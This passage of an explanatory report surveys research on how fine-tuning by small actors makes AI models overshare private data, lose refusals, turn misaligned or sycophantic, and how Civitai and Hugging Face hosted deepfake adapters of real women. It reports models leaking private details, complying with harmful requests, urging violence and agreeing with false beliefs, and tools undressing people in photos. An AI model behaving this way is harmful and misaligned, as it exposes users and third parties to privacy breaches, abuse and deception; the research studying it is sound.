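The privacy direction, v, is a direction in a layer's activations, the list of numbers the layer produces for a piece of text. The similarity between v before and after fine-tuning can range from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite direction). For v, this similarity dropped sharply from about layer 25 onward, reaching −0.75 in the last layer, while a similar direction for common-sense questions hardly changed in any layer. Because the private answer to a PrivacyLens question is always "No", part of the reversal in v may reflect the model's switch from "No" to "Yes".

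In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) independently support the location. They studied four open-weight models without fine-tuning them, and used the models' activations to try to tell appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, early layers scored 0.53 and deeper layers more than 0.90. But a single direction scored only 0.43 on an established set of privacy scenarios, compared with 0.77 for three directions combined. Goel and colleagues' single direction therefore probably captures only part of what changed.

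Wang and colleagues also found that a model can represent a privacy norm and still break it. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of their role-play scenarios, even though its activations distinguished acceptable from unacceptable disclosures almost perfectly. Goel and colleagues think that fine-tuning overwrites the norms. It may instead leave much of the model's knowledge of them in place but weaken its influence on the answer, which might make the damage easier to repair. Wang and colleagues cut the leakage to 5% by adjusting the activations while the model ran, using separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. They have not tried this on a model that overshares because of fine-tuning.

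### Evidence from other models and other groups

The evidence for privacy collapse still comes mainly from one paper, which Goel and colleagues published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. No other group seems to have directly replicated it. The newest of the six models, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and small actors will soon be unable to fine-tune the five OpenAI models. The automated judge adds some uncertainty to the CIMemories results. Two people checked 30 of the answers and agreed with each other on 93.3%, but the paper gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with them.

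The closest independent support comes from *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of research agents that work with private documents and also search the web, where their search queries can reveal what the documents contain. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, by rewarding it for completing its tasks. Its success rate rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, and its leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. A second automated judge gave higher figures but found the same increase. The training and the kind of leak were both different, but the result supports the broader claim that optimising a model for usefulness can make it more likely to leak private information.

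Fine-tuning can also reduce oversharing. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training that teaches agents to decide whether an action is safe before they take it. The training data had no privacy tasks, yet the training reduced the share of PrivacyLens messages with a leak from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. Qwen2.5 also became slightly more helpful, but Phi-4 became less helpful, which explains most of its drop in leaks.

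Models from 2026 often overshare before anyone fine-tunes them. In *Capable but Careless*, a study with the same lead author, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 recent models access to an invented user's calendar, messages and to-do list. Leak rates ranged from 13.7% of scenarios for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among open-weight models that roughly fit on a top gaming card, Gemma 4 26B leaked in 67.5% of scenarios and Qwen3.6 35B in 76.9%. The researchers had searched for scenarios in which other models leaked, so these rates are better for comparing models than for predicting everyday leaks. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a contact named Nora the remaining items on a to-do list as a status update, and it sent all twelve, including the vet and the dry-cleaner.

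A model that already leaks private information in most difficult cases has less room to get worse with fine-tuning. For someone starting today, the choice of base model may matter as much as the training data. Fine-tuning could still seriously weaken privacy protection in models that leak less, but neither study tested that on a 2026 model.

### What reduces the leaks

Goel and colleagues tried two changes to the training data. In one, they scored each example by how strongly it pushed the model away from the privacy direction, then dropped the worst 10%. For the empathetic conversations, this reduced the loss on PrivacyLens from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. The worst-scoring examples tended to be personal confessions that met with sympathy. A conversation with a user who felt claustrophobic on a crowded train got one of the lowest scores, while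 a question about Apple Watch icons scored much better. The filter is awkward for a companion because it would remove the conversations its maker most wants it to learn from.

The other change was to mix cautious examples into the helpful office data, but with half of each, GPT-4o mini still lost 65% of its original score. Rewarding privacy directly seems to work better. In *MosaicLeaks*, a reward for both success and privacy, together with a prompt about leakage, reduced leakage to 5.1% and kept the success rate at 57.4%. But training with rewards is considerably harder to set up than ordinary fine-tuning, and few hobbyists are likely to attempt it.

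Instructions are much easier, and they seem to work better on recent models than on older ones. Shao and colleagues found that a privacy reminder made little difference to what models wrote, and in Mireshghallah and colleagues' tests it led models to share either everything or nothing. Goel and Gurevych had more success when they told three models to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person to know, before writing. In scenarios that the models did not refuse, the average leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of messages that included the necessary information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Using a separate model to censor each finished message also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much that only 22.5% of the messages still served their purpose. It is unclear whether such instructions would help a model that fine-tuning has already made careless.

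Tom and Ana have simpler options. Ana can require the companion to show her every message before it goes out, although she would have to read each one carefully. She can also keep the companion for conversation and let an unmodified model handle her email. If she wants the companion to arrange meetings, she can limit what it can access. Many calendar programs can share free and busy times without appointment names, and the companion needs only those times to move a meeting to three o'clock.

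## How fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, which is a separate problem from oversharing. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo part of a model's safety training, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models on popular public datasets for *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains similar material about images. After one pass over the data, each model received 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share that got a 5.

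| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In every case, models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. Home users often choose small batches to save memory.

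Qi and colleagues also showed that someone can cheaply remove a model's refusals on purpose. Losing refusals by accident matters more for a well-meaning small actor, who has no reason to check for it.

The researchers suggested two possible causes. Fine-tuning might erase the model's safety training by changing the weights that stored it. Or the new data might shift the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, because the assistant complies in every example and the model sees no refusals. The researchers did not test which explanation was right.

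### Whether the model forgets what is harmful

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation on newer models. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Each LoRA run used only 1,600 examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

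How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Across the seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21, and training on a set of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. School maths problems and medical exam questions had little effect, though the maths problems considerably weakened one model's refusals. The table gives compliance rates for five of the models, with the range across the LoRA runs that weakened refusals.

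| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 34.0% to 59.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 46.2% to 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 18.1% to 23.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 23.3% to 33.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 13.2% to 21.9% |

To find out whether the models had forgotten what is harmful, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

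d′ = (average score of harmful requests − average score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores,

and divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before. At the last word or symbol of the request, every fine-tuned model kept at least 97% of the original separation, including the one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38%, while those that still refused kept 87%.

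The fine-tuned models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction faded just before they answered. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, Wang and co-workers found that a model could represent a privacy norm and still break it.

### Emergent misalignment

A model with weak refusals misbehaves when someone asks it to, but fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave unasked. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity.

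The effect is real but less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, whose score on a test of deception worsened by 23.1 percentage points. Only two of 12 open-weight models trained on the same kind of code became misaligned in both runs, and those two each have more than 200 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original study's headline rate of 20% came from eight questions its researchers picked for their interesting answers. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

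Emergent misalignment tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the skill being trained. Stopping early probably does less to preserve ordinary refusals. After 25 of 200 training steps in Cao and colleagues' experiment, the models that ended up with weaker refusals had already lost half of the separation just before the answer.

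Domingues and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% after, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.236 for Qwen3 8B, so small models are also affected. The two newest models shifted least, with averages of 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, although Gemma still became noticeably more deceptive. These results are encouraging for anyone starting today, but the Qwen3.8 result may have a technical cause. Most of that model's layers use an unusual design, and the adapter changed only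 parts of them.

These datasets contained bad answers. When the researchers trained on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. Cao and colleagues did find damage from harmless data, but they measured something different and used a learning rate 20 times higher, so the two results may not conflict.

Private archives probably fall in between. Most of Tom's messages to his friends are kind or dull, but years of chat will also include spiteful jokes, lies and bad medical advice. Nobody knows how much of this is enough to affect the rest of a model's behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, so results from one dataset may not hold for another.

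### Warm models that agree too easily

Many people who fine-tune a companion want it to sound warmer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this changes. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbot's replies rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on the results, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the dataset size as 1,617 conversations.

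The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. Their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 11.9 points higher when the user said they were sad. When the user stated a false belief, the difference was 11 points. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed.

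Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, and they did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the loss of accuracy. Prompting the models to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently than fine-tuning them to be warm.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a refusal test would not have caught the problem. Suppose Ana tells Tom's companion that she is miserable and will stop taking her hormone tablets because she thinks they are poisoning her. She needs the companion to disagree with her, not refuse a request, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that training for warmth makes disagreement less likely.

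### How close the tests come to private writing

No published study appears to have measured a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning on real diaries, private messages or therapy transcripts. Two other experiments used data somewhat closer to this kind of material than Alpaca is.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B to play each of 95 characters. The average refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, with larger drops for more villainous characters. A model fine-tuned to imitate a real person has a similar purpose, but the researchers trained these models on a public role-play dataset.

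*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of fine-tuning on posts written by AI agents and on a large sample of Reddit posts. Qwen2.5 14B answered 36.6% of questions about common misconceptions correctly before fine-tuning and about 21% after training on the Reddit posts. Training on the AI agents' posts lowered the score by a similar amount. The researchers did not measure refusals, and the scores for harmful attitudes varied too much to show a clear effect.

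| Training data | Similarity to private writing | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and helpful answers (Qi and colleagues, Cao and colleagues) | Low | Often much weaker |
| Role-play as characters (Zhao, Hu and colleagues) | Similar purpose to a clone, but not private messages | Weaker |
| Chatbot conversations with warmer replies (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Real users' messages, but machine-written replies | Little change |
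| Empathetic conversations (Goel and colleagues) | Emotional subjects, but a public dataset | Little change on a test of malicious tasks |
| Reddit posts (Brach and colleagues) | Real people's writing, but public | Not measured |

The two datasets closest to therapy in subject matter left refusals mostly intact. But a chat clone also learns to stop sounding like an assistant, as the role-play models did, and its training data contains few of the polite refusals that developers teach. Fine-tuning therefore seems more likely than not to weaken a clone's refusals. A companion trained on supportive messages might keep most of its refusals but become less truthful. Both are guesses, and testing them would require private data from people who had agreed to its use.

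### When nobody tests the result

An organisation that tests every new version of a model before release can manage weakened refusals, but a small actor usually checks only whether the model does what they wanted. Tom will notice if his companion sounds wrong, but he is unlikely to test whether it refuses to help with fraud. He may also assume that the base model's good safety record still applies. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose maker trusts the original safety training too much.

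A fine-tuning recipe that preserved refusals for someone else may still weaken them when used again. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random starting point. Compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points between runs, and in one case by 26.

A basic test still takes little work. Tom could give the model 20 requests from a public safety benchmark before and after training. If a model would comply with 20% of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all of 20 randomly chosen ones is 0.8²⁰, about 1%. He should spread the requests across several topics, because refusals weaken more on some topics than on others.

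Even a good safety score can be misleading. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset, that produced a death threat about voting when the original model had not. The paper warns that a model can refuse most requests and still do harm with the few it answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that automated safety ratings are also unreliable for incoherent answers, which fine-tuned models sometimes give.

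People who talk to a homemade companion may be lonely, grieving or ill, and they may trust it because a friend made it. A company can withdraw a bad version of a commercial chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). Tom can also withdraw his companion if it runs only on his computer and he hears about the problem, but he cannot recall copies of the adapter once he has published it.

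### The limits of screening the data

Screening the training data can catch openly harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues tested several tools on 100 harmful answers, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 21 and GPT-4 flagged all 100. Better screening would help, but subtler examples got past every tool they tested. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets also weakened refusals, though neither was made with harmful intent.

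Training examples that are acceptable in themselves can also teach a model to behave badly. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on behaviour appropriate in one setting, then tested in a setting where it was inappropriate. In the privacy tests, the rate of bad answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model. Checking the examples one at a time could not have revealed the problem, because each was acceptable in its original setting. Similarly, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

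Having an outsider screen the messages would also give up some of the privacy that training at home protects. Testing the finished model is more informative and does not require showing the messages to anyone.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers argue that developers should build safeguards that later training cannot easily remove. Such safeguards would help small actors most, because those actors would not have to do anything. Casper and colleagues review two main approaches.

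One defense is to filter the original training data. If a developer removes most texts about dangerous pathogens before training, for example, the model never learns much about them, and a little fine-tuning cannot supply the missing knowledge. This has worked well in several experiments on whole scientific fields, although one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. A filtered model can still use a textbook that someone puts in its prompt.

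Filtering training data does not make refusals last, because refusing is a learned behavior rather than a body of knowledge. Filtering would also do little to prevent the harms most likely to come from private data. A model needs only ordinary conversational skills to impersonate a friend or agree with a false belief, and no developer can filter out those skills.

Another idea is to shape a model's habits from the start of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what the original training data said about AI. This changed how the four models behaved at first, but all of them became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

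Tamper-resistant training, the other approach in Casper and colleagues' review, is meant to make a model's safeguards hard to undo. Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples. Independent testers have usually broken the safeguards within several hundred training steps, and the methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues think practical methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning more laborious.

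That may be enough to protect against accidents, since ordinary messages presumably wear down a safeguard more slowly than hostile ones. But personal archives can be large, and a single pass over 100,000 training examples in batches of eight takes 12,500 steps. Few developers publish tests that would show whether their safeguards last for that many steps. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning beforehand.

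Closed models may be no safer than open-weight models once customers can fine-tune them. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Qi and co-workers, concludes that fine-tuning services bring the two much closer in risk.

For now, the more practical protections are ones the person doing the fine-tuning adds. The simplest is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such examples to the Alpaca dataset, the share of requests to which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That is still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning, and adding 1,000 examples worked no better.

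More elaborate methods preserve more of a model's refusals. Zhao, Hu and colleagues identify the training examples most likely to weaken safety for a given character, then penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour on them. In a test with ten characters, Llama 3 8B refused 92.5% of harmful requests with this method and 76.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, and it played the roles about equally well either way. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also preserves more refusals after training on school maths problems, but in one of its tests accuracy on such problems was 63.5%, against 72.5% with ordinary LoRA. Both methods require special training code.

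A separate filter, like the one Batan Arachchige and colleagues used for private details, is easier. Tom could have an unmodified model check every message to and from the companion and intervene when something looks dangerous. Training the companion on his messages does not change the filter's weights.

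## Civitai and image models of real people

Copying a person is often the purpose of fine-tuning an image model, whereas a chat clone that reveals Mira's diagnosis has usually learned more than its owner intended. Someone fine-tunes a model on photographs of a real woman, and the resulting adapter can put her in any scene a user describes. People have published tens of thousands of these adapters, which makes this the best-measured case of individuals fine-tuning AI on other people's data.

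Most of them appeared on Civitai, a website where users share image models and pictures made with them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site opened in 2022 and had about 3 million registered users by November 2024.

### How researchers counted the models

An image model of this kind turns a written description into a picture. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures and adjusts the model's weights to make it better at removing the noise. The finished model can start from pure noise and produce a new picture that fits a description. Further training on photographs of one person enables it to depict that person's face and body.

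Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the records of all 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". An initial review showed that nearly all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, often called deepfakes. Users downloaded the models 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80% of the models were LoRA adapters.

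The number of downloads may exceed the number of users, since one person can download many models. It is also a poor guide to the number of pictures, because each copy can produce as many as its owner likes.

A total of 2,804 users had uploaded the models. Half of them had uploaded exactly one, while a single user had uploaded 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open-weight image model with better picture quality than earlier ones. In December 2024 alone, users added almost 2,400 models of real people.

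Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion, an older open-weight family, on Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face, excluding versions with very few downloads. They manually reviewed the names and descriptions and found 2,083 models of identifiable people. Of these models, 96% depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups.

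The tag also covered people who are not celebrities in the ordinary sense. More than 1,000 of the models carried a tag for Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. This single example doesn't show how many little-known people are in the collection.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025; published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026) used a different measure and got a similar total. It relied on Civitai's own marker for models of real people, which appeared on 33,804 of 221,304 adapters, or about 15%. Wagner and Cetinic identified 16,078 named individuals after removing version numbers, undoing disguised spellings and merging duplicates. A language model guessed each person's profession from the name and tags. Actors were the largest group, and among women adult performers came second. The two studies overlap heavily, so adding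 their totals together would count many models twice.

### Twenty ordinary photographs

Hawkins and colleagues report that someone can train an adapter in 15 minutes with as few as 20 pictures and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive gaming computer can have. They took these figures from model descriptions and online tutorials, and did not train any adapters themselves. Some of the most popular adapters used about 200 pictures, but many people have 20 clear photographs of themselves online, on social media or an employer's website.

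The training photographs don't have to be sensitive. WeClone needs private messages, but the holiday pictures Mira shared so that people could see her on a beach may be visible to anyone. An adapter trained on them can produce a realistic picture of her naked, even though none of the photographs show her that way. Filtering out sensitive material before training wouldn't prevent this, because the photographs contain none.

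Differential privacy and similar defences don't help either, because the whole aim here is for the model to learn one person's appearance.

### How much of the use is sexual

The tags alone are weak evidence of sexual use. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy", but only 77 models "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). They had a reason to avoid such words, because Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on the site, though not the models that could make them. Hawkins and colleagues found that some creators hinted at sexual use in their descriptions, including one who wrote that the training pictures had been explicit.

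Other evidence is indirect. Adult performers were the subjects of 14 of the 100 most downloaded models. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of pictures on Civitai with mature content, from revealing clothes to explicit sex, rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024, though most of those pictures may not show real people.

Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, for ethical reasons, and neither study covered what people did with the files on their own computers. Given who the subjects are, many people probably use the models to make sexual images, but nobody has measured what share do.

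### Paid requests

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer a reward for a model or picture they wanted. The reward was in Buzz, a virtual currency sold at $1 per 1,000. Soon after the launch, the technology news site 404 Media found at least one request for a model or picture of a private person with no significant public presence online (*Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*).

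Ghosh and colleagues studied all 4,847 publicly visible requests from roughly the first 14 months. About 61% were for a LoRA adapter and 30% for finished images. They point out that an adapter is reusable, so a single paid request can lead to images long after the transaction.

A language model search, with results checked by a human, found 323 requests involving real people. Of these, 290 were for women, 32 for men and one for a non-binary person. Only 24 were openly sexual. The true number is probably higher, because the language model refused to process the most explicit pictures and judged those requests by their text. Buyers can also use an adapter to make sexual images even if the request's description was harmless.

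By August 2024, Civitai's rules prohibited all requests for real people, but in practice the site often just displayed a notice about using a real person's likeness. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

### Payment processors force a ban

In spring 2025, payment processors pressured Civitai, which depended on card payments. According to Wagner and Cetinic, the site at first only removed the "celebrity" tag from some models and stopped showing pictures of real people among pornographic ones, but left the adapters online.

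In May 2025, Civitai banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the company cited payment processors and new rules in the United States and Europe. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models, a figure 404 Media took from Wagner and Cetinic's research.

The payment companies achieved in a few weeks what years of complaints and Civitai's own rules had not. But they can only put pressure on sites that need card payments, and nobody elected them to decide which pictures people may make. They were also protecting their own reputations, which is a different aim from protecting the women in the pictures.

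Most people who made the models don't seem to have done it mainly for money. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that all the tips for "Celebrity" models added up to about $1,500. Cutting off payments could therefore change what Civitai was willing to host without doing much to discourage its users.

### The copies on Hugging Face

Users had started saving the models before the ban took effect, and Civitai gave the original uploaders a short period before removing their models. By July 2025, more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about a tenth as many as Civitai had deleted, though there may have been more copies elsewhere. Many had bland names that didn't indicate whom they depicted.

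Hugging Face is one of the main places where researchers and companies share AI models, so it has far more legitimate material to protect than Civitai and far more to search through. Its rules banned sexual content made without explicit consent but were less clear about models that could make such content. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a broader rule against content published without the consent of the people represented, but 404 Media found nothing that explicitly banned models of real people.

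Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still online a week later. At least one was for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. When the journalists sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, it removed only some of the models and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify content that broke its rules.

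A year later, in July 2026, a review by WIRED magazine still found pages on Hugging Face promoting tools for undressing people in photographs, as well as models that could potentially sexualise named celebrities and politicians.

Civitai's own ban was not watertight either. Ghosh and colleagues still found requests for real people on the site when they wrote their paper.

### Why removing an adapter differs from removing an image

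Suppose a former colleague makes a fake nude picture of Mira and posts it. If every website deletes the picture, the harm stops growing, although people who saw it will remember it. If the colleague posts an adapter instead, anyone who downloads it can keep making pictures of her in new scenes, on a computer that no website can inspect. Wagner and Cetinic describe shared models as tools for making endless new content.

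Deleting an adapter from Civitai stops new downloads but doesn't affect existing copies. The "Celebrity" models had been downloaded an average of about 430 times each by the end of 2024, so a typical one had spread widely before Civitai deleted it.

Automatic matching also works less well against pictures made with an adapter. Services such as StopNCII let people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture, and participating websites then block uploads that match it. Each generated picture is new, so Mira would have to find it and register it first. A website can fingerprint the adapter file, but it would need to know about the file, and a different adapter trained on the same photographs would not match.

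Adapters are harder to moderate than pictures, which a moderator can check by looking at them. An adapter is a file of numbers, and its page may show a harmless portrait or no image. To find out what the adapter does, the moderator has to run it or rely on the uploader's description.

Civitai had a procedure for people who wanted their likeness removed, but they had to know that the adapter existed. Wagner and Cetinic object that this puts the burden on the victim, usually after others have downloaded the file. Software for protecting photographs isn't very reliable. Some programs add faint distortions to confuse image models, but most of the older methods fail against LoRA fine-tuning, and the newer ones need constant updates. They also do nothing for photographs that are already online.

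Removal is still worthwhile because it makes the models harder to find and deters people who would use a ready-made model but would never train their own. This mostly benefits famous women, because many strangers want adapters of them. It helps someone like Mira much less, because the person most likely to target her knows her, has photographs of her, and could train an adapter without publishing it.

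### Tools that need only one photograph

Some newer tools don't need an adapter of the person. The user uploads a photograph and describes a change, and the model makes it. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of the research group AI Forensics tested such tools on Hugging Face, which hosts free browser-based demonstrations called Spaces.

They first had a language model read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded. Next they gave the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photograph of a clothed person and a short, direct request to undress the person. Seven of the nine models did so.

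Finally, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. These looked ordinary but recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, classified them with a language model and checked a sample by hand.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the photograph | 83% of sexual requests |
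| Of those, aimed at women | 95% |
| Aimed at an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual requests |
| Involving a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all requests |

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such tools, because they had not advertised theirs for sexual use. But the figure could also be too high, because people whose requests failed may have tried again in different words. People who want to undress someone in a photograph also have to look for a tool without safeguards, whereas any commercial editor can remove a background. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the photographs showed real people.

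The low share of public figures is perhaps the most important result. Requests to an editing tool better show whom people target when they don't expect an audience. The counts on Civitai make deepfakes look like mainly a problem for celebrities because people publish adapters that others will want, and few strangers want one of a private person like Mira.

As with chat clones, making a single convincing fake no longer requires fine-tuning. An adapter is probably still better for making many different pictures of the same person, since editing a photograph starts from only one view. Deleting every adapter would still leave much of the problem.

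Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used, but said it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole site. US senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain this in a letter of 30 July 2026, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She also asked how many such tools it had removed and how victims could report them, and gave the company until 20 August to reply.

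A week after the report, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can make sexual images of people (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The prototype suggests that the company could find the worst tools without reading anyone's requests. This doesn't directly contradict the company, because testing each tool is a different task from monitoring everything users do with it.

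### Laws on images and laws on models

Most laws in this area deal with images. The table shows the main ones and whether they apply to someone who publishes an adapter but no sexual pictures.

| Law | In force | What it covers | An adapter on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones | Not directly |
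| Sharing offence (England and Wales) | January 2024 | Sharing such images | Not directly |
| Creation offence (England and Wales) | February 2026 | Making such images or asking someone to make them | Not directly |
| Directive 2024/1385 (EU) | National laws due by June 2027 | Making sexual fakes and then publishing them | Not directly |
| AI Act ban (EU) | 2 December 2026 | Offering or using AI systems that make such images | Unclear |

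The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. Sites that mainly host users' content must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. Both parts are about images, so Mira could use the law to get a fake picture taken down, but it gives her no clear way to demand the removal of an adapter that has not yet produced one.

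The British creation offence goes further, since it applies even if the maker never shows the picture to anyone. It is also harder to enforce, because Mira and the police are unlikely to find out about a picture that someone makes and keeps at home. Transformer noted in July 2025 that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making such images. In December 2025 the British government announced plans to ban tools designed to undress people in images.

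The new European ban targets the tools themselves. It is part of a package of changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The package came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that national governments added the ban in March 2026 to the Commission's proposal of November 2025, while the European Parliament put forward a similar one. By then, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had caused an international outcry by producing thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

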